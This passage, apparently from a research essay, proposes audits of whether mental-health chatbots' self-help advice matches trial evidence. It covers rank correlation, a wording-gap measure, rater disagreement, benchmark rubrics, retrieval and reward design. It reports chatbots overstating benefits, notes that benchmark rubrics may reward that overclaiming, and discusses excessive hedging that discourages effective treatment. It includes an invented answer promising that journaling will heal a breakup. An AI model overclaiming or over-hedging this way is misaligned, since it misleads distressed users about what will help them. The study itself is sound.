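A list of yes-or-no questions is the best way to score fit. For expressive writing, the list would include whether the chatbot asked about flashbacks and suicidal thoughts before giving instructions, whether it asked about brooding, and whether it said how long to write and when to stop. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a safety test for chatbots that talk with adolescents, requires its automatic judge to cite the messages behind each pass or fail. The same rule would suit this audit, because anyone who doubted a score could look up the cited messages.

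### Ignorance or poor expression

The direct question in the last step helps to explain any overclaiming. A model's claim that journaling relieves depression may come from wrong information about the evidence. But a model may also summarize the trials accurately when asked about them and still tell an upset person that journaling will heal them.

| | Advice matches the evidence | Advice overclaims |
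|---|---|---|
| Direct answer is right | No problem found | The model can report the evidence but doesn't use it in advice |
| Direct answer is wrong | Caution may be luck or habit | The model probably lacks the evidence |

Giving a model a systematic review might help if its direct answer about the evidence is wrong, but is unlikely to be enough if that answer is already right.

Auditors need to ask a neutral question, such as "In randomised trials, how much does expressive writing change depressive symptoms compared with writing about neutral subjects, and how certain is that estimate?" They should also word it in several ways, because a single correct answer could be a lucky guess. The open-weight models that Tayebi Arasteh tested graded evidence no better than chance.

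### An invented example

In this invented example, an audit covers only five techniques, A to E. Reviewers rank the techniques from 1 (best supported) to 5, and coders rank them by how prominently a chatbot recommends them.

| Technique | Evidence rank | Recommendation rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
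| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). With n techniques and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here the squared differences add up to 14, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 14) / (5 × 24) = 1 − 84/120 = 0.30

The chatbot's order agrees weakly with the evidence, but five techniques are too few to conclude anything, because 41 of the 120 possible orders would give a correlation of 0.30 or more. With 20 techniques, a correlation of about 0.45 would be statistically significant by the usual threshold.

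Now suppose a second chatbot recommends the techniques in exactly the right order. Its correlation is 1. But this is how it describes them:

| Technique | Evidence supports | Chatbot's wording implies | Size gap | Certainty gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Moderate effect, moderate certainty | Large effect, high certainty | +1 | +1 |
| B | Moderate effect, low certainty | Large effect, high certainty | +1 | +2 |
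| C | Small effect, moderate certainty | Moderate effect, high certainty | +1 | +1 |
| D | Small effect, low certainty | Moderate effect, high certainty | +1 | +2 |
| E | Trivial effect, moderate certainty | Small effect, high certainty | +1 | +1 |

This chatbot overclaims for every technique, and the correlation can't detect it, because the order of the recommendations says nothing about how strongly each one is worded. The audit therefore needs a second measure:

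wording gap = average of (level claimed − level supported)

The second chatbot's gap is +1.0 for size and +1.4 for certainty, where positive numbers mean overselling and negative numbers mean underselling. Because the gap is an average, a chatbot that oversold writing by two levels and undersold exercise by two would score zero. Auditors should therefore also report the shares of claims that are too strong and too weak.

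### Errors in the answer key

The correlation also depends heavily on how the reviewers rank the evidence. If they swapped the ranks of B and C in the first table, the squared differences would add up to 8 and the correlation would double to 0.60, with no change in the chatbot's answers.

Mental health experts can disagree widely when they rate chatbot answers. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers on eight qualities after a 90-minute training session. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. For correctness, defined as conformity with clinical evidence, it was 0.20.

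More training might not have fixed this disagreement. One psychiatrist rated 92% of the answers 2 out of 5 for stating limits, because few of them reminded the user that they came from an AI. When a colleague gave an answer 4, this psychiatrist nearly always gave it 2, so the average of 3 reflected neither rater's judgment. The clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* also still disagreed after two training sessions.

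Reviewers seem to agree more when the questions are narrower. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) asked medical experts to check individual statements instead of whole answers. Their agreement on whether a statement was factual had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51, compared with 0.07 for the psychiatrists' agreement on correctness. The topics and the experts differed, so the narrower task may not account for the whole gap. Still, the result is a good reason to have reviewers fill in numbers from meta-analyses instead of asking them whether an answer "reflects the evidence".

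The audit should report any disagreement that remains among reviewers. Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues (2025), in *Mindbench.ai*, a platform for comparing models, favour reporting numerical ratings with their spread. In one of their examples, experts gave a dismissive reply an average of −2.14 and a sensitive one +2.14, but their ratings of the dismissive reply varied almost three times as much. Auditors could likewise calculate the correlation for each reviewer's ranking and publish the range.

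If nobody has tested a technique, reviewers should mark its effect as unknown, not zero, and leave it out of the ranking. If a chatbot says that such a technique works, coders can still count that as an overclaim. Publication bias can also inflate the effect sizes in the answer key, so auditors should score answers against both corrected and uncorrected figures.

Evidence tables also go out of date. A table based on the best review available in 1998 would support a chatbot that promised a moderate benefit from expressive writing. Cochrane's estimate for exercise has risen since 2013, so a table based on the older estimate would wrongly penalise a chatbot for saying that exercise may moderately reduce depression. Every score should include the date of the evidence table used.

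### What existing benchmarks reward

*CARE-MH* (Sprigler, Zhao and Ding, 2026) combined the scoring rules of three mental health benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, into 17 measures. One gives credit for "clear, actionable steps", another for advice tailored to the person, and another for encouragement. None assesses whether the answer describes the strength of the evidence correctly.

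The other rubrics are similar. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), whose benchmark is one of those three, rates answers on seven qualities, including guidance and empathy. *HEART* (2026) compares emotional support from people and models.

| Rubric | Credit for practical advice | Closest item to strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sprigler and colleagues | Clear steps or structured guidance | Agreement with accepted knowledge; trustworthiness |
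| Badawi and colleagues | Next steps and recommendations | Following mental health guidelines |
| *HEART* | A concrete next step | None |
| Jafari and colleagues | Practical next steps and hope | Conformity with clinical evidence |

Jafari and colleagues' correctness item comes closest to testing whether advice matches the evidence. A strict rater could use it to mark down "writing will heal you", but only if the rater knew the trials of expressive writing. The trustworthiness item in *CARE-MH* mentions uncertainty but combines it with safety and correctness in a single score.

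So an answer that promises relief and gives a nightly writing schedule could score well on most of these rubrics. It would be more accurate to say that writing probably won't change the person's mood much, but that answer might lose points for being less encouraging. If developers train models to score highly, the models may learn to overclaim, though none of these papers tested that.

The items on accuracy may also be too easy. When Sprigler and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, six leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, scored between 9.88 and 10 out of 10 for factual and clinical consistency. All six may have been nearly perfect, but scores so close together can't show which model overclaims least. Badawi and colleagues found that AI judges systematically gave higher scores than human experts. Sprigler and colleagues also found that newer AI judges can give lower scores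 than older ones to identical answers, so an audit that uses AI coders has to keep the same coder throughout.

Other benchmarks focus on danger. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) covers only suicide risk, and *K-Bench* covers suicide, self-harm, substance misuse and domestic violence. Those priorities are sensible, but a chatbot could pass both tests and still exaggerate the benefits of journaling in every conversation.

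### Giving the model the evidence

Retrieval, in which software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers, doesn't reliably improve the answers. Kim and colleagues tested a standard version on 200 medical questions and found that only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and that 31% of the questions got no relevant passages at all. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that experts judged factual fell from 68% to 62%.

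An improved version of retrieval rewrote the search query and filtered out irrelevant passages. All nine models tested did better with it than with standard retrieval, but the two strongest did no better than without retrieval, so the best current chatbots might gain little from it on ordinary medical questions. Expressive writing could be an exception, if a model has learned a mistaken view of the technique from popular articles and one good review would correct it.

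The match between advice and evidence also depends on what the software retrieves. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the trials behind Cochrane reviews and asked what the reviewers had concluded. The best model was right 62% of the time. Models did worst when the correct answer was that the effect was uncertain. DeepSeek V3 matched the review in 92% of cases when every trial supported the review's conclusion, but in only 41% when none did. Telling models to consider study design and grade the evidence didn't solve the problem.

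These models are at least 18 months old, and newer ones may be better at weighing trials. It still makes sense to retrieve the finished review, because experts have already weighed the trials in it. A search for individual trials of expressive writing could easily turn up a few small, early, favourable ones.

DiGiacomo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, tried this approach for long COVID. A chatbot that used one guideline and three systematic reviews won between 57.5% and 65% of its overall comparisons with versions that used other collections. The test had only 20 questions, and GPT-4o was the sole judge. Chance alone would produce a win rate of at least 60% on 20 questions about a quarter of the time, so a 60% win rate is weak evidence. The example answers are more persuasive. When it searched all of PubMed, a huge database of medical papers, the chatbot recommended exercise training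 based on research into other diseases, although long COVID specialists warn that standard exercise programmes can make symptoms worse.

A later system from the same university comes closer to what self-help advice needs. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science*, describe a long COVID chatbot for clinicians that links 74 trial reports to GRADE ratings for each outcome. GPT-4o rated the chatbot's answers 4.31 out of 5, about the same as those of OpenEvidence, a commercial medical chatbot (4.27). Nobody checked whether the wording of the answers matched the certainty ratings, which is what the wording gap would measure.

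*META-RAG* (2025) proposes ranking retrieved studies by how reliable they are, how much they agree with each other and how well they apply to the patient. For a distressed new mother, such a system should rank trials of expressive writing after childbirth above trials in students.

### Changing the wording

Retrieval can't fix everything, because models often broaden a study's conclusions even when given its abstract. To standardize the wording, a developer could store the size of each technique's effect and the certainty of the evidence, and have the chatbot use the matching phrase from Santesso and colleagues' table. For expressive writing and depressive symptoms in physically healthy adults without PTSD, that phrase is "probably results in little to no difference".

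In Santesso and colleagues' survey, 84 of 85 people agreed that such statements should reflect both size and certainty. But most were specialists in research methods, and only 13% described themselves mainly as readers of reviews. Respondents rated whether the phrases were acceptable, so the survey doesn't show what someone with low mood would understand by them. Some respondents pointed out that "may" could mean "may or may not".

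Santesso and colleagues also warn against applying the phrases automatically, since the result can be monotonous. A chatbot could rephrase them to sound more natural but might drop the "probably". *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) is about this kind of distortion when models rewrite text. Any check on the wording should therefore come after the final rewrite.

Chatbots could be trained to word their advice carefully by default. Words like "probably" often fail to track a model's confidence, according to research cited in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026). *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method that made models' hedges better calibrated. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) pursues a similar goal with rewards.

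But faithful wording isn't the same as proportionate wording. A model is faithful if it sounds as sure as it is, even when it has the evidence wrong. The reward would have to depend on the evidence table instead, for example:

reward = preference score − k × (size of the wording gap, ignoring its sign)

Suppose confident wording adds 0.5 to the preference score but overstates the evidence by one level. Overclaiming then raises the total reward if k is below 0.5 and lowers it if k is above 0.5. Because the formula ignores the sign of the error, understating the evidence for exercise by one level incurs the same penalty. None of these papers tested this kind of reward on self-help advice, and any errors in the evidence table would carry over into the reward.

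A separate program could instead flag poorly supported claims before the user sees them. *RIGOURATE* scores scientific claims for overstatement by comparing them with the evidence behind them, and a similar tool could compare a chatbot's draft with the table. It would have to check more than the wording, since a plain claim like "writing reduces anxiety" can still overstate the evidence. This approach is untested for health advice, and false alarms would make the chatbot needlessly cautious.

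### Asking before advising

Better wording doesn't help someone whom the technique doesn't suit. The remedy is for the chatbot to ask a few questions first, but this has the least direct evidence of all. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* gives credit for asking directly about suicide when a user shows signs of risk, but none of these benchmarks checks whether a chatbot asks about brooding before it suggests writing.

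An inexpensive experiment could test whether chatbots give more suitable advice when they ask questions first. Researchers would give each simulated user fixed facts, such as having nightmares after a crash, to reveal only if asked. They would randomly assign chatbots to ask questions first or answer straight away, and coders would compare how often each group's advice fitted the facts. A trial with real people would also have to count how many left before answering the questions.

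### When caution goes too far

Too much hedging can also do harm, by discouraging people from trying something that works. Suppose a chatbot recommends exercise to 1,000 people with depression, and heavy hedging lowers the share who follow the advice from 75% to 65%. Then 100 fewer people exercise. Since exercise leads about 15 more people in every 100 to improve a lot, about 15 fewer people would improve that much. The ten-point drop is invented for illustration.

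One psychiatrist whom Jafari and colleagues interviewed worried about replies that are safe but "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". Hedging everything equally also removes useful information. If a chatbot says that exercise, gratitude lists and expressive writing all "may help some people", the reader can't tell that exercise has much better support.

A user's distress may make this worse. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites research in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. An audit should therefore include calm and upset versions of the same message and compare their wording gaps.

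### One answer, before and after

Suppose someone asks, "Would journaling help me get over my breakup?" Here is an invented answer of the kind the audit is meant to catch:

> Yes, definitely! Journaling is an evidence-based way to heal after a breakup. If you write about your feelings every night, you'll process the pain and start to feel like yourself again.

If the reviewers' table lists a trivial effect on low mood with moderate certainty, this answer is three levels too high for size and one too high for certainty. It also sets no end date and asks nothing about the person. A better answer might be:

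> Writing about your feelings probably won't change your mood much. In trials with generally healthy adults, it made little or no lasting difference to low mood on average. Regular exercise has better evidence and may help more. Some people still find the writing worthwhile, and I can explain the version researchers tested. Before I do, have you had nightmares, flashbacks or any thoughts of ending your life? And do you keep going over the breakup, trying to work out why it happened? If the answer to either question is yes, I'd suggest something else.

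The revised answer gives the evidence before asking any questions, so a person who leaves without replying still learns something true. It leaves out the instructions until the person's replies show whether the exercise is suitable. The first answer could easily score higher on a rubric that rewards concrete steps and encouragement.

### Rules on health claims

Developers face little regulatory pressure to make this change. The US Federal Trade Commission expects companies to have sound scientific evidence before they advertise a product's health benefits. That applies to a company that says its journaling app reduces anxiety, but it is much less clear that it applies to a general chatbot that says the same about writing in a notebook, since nobody is selling the exercise.

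Companies can also avoid stricter medical rules by marketing their products as wellness tools. Dwyer and colleagues report that most mental health apps escaped regulation this way, and that most companies offering AI "therapy" now say in the small print that they don't provide clinical services. They count at least 60 published frameworks for evaluating or regulating AI, but argue that none gives people usable guidance on today's models.

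Santesso and colleagues provide the closest professional guidance on wording, but it is voluntary and meant mainly for people who write reviews. Comparing models publicly may bring improvement sooner. Dwyer and colleagues developed a platform with the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American organisation for patients and families. It describes each model through yes-or-no and numerical questions on subjects such as privacy and data storage. It could add questions on whether the developer publishes the evidence behind the model's self-help advice and how large the model's wording gap is.
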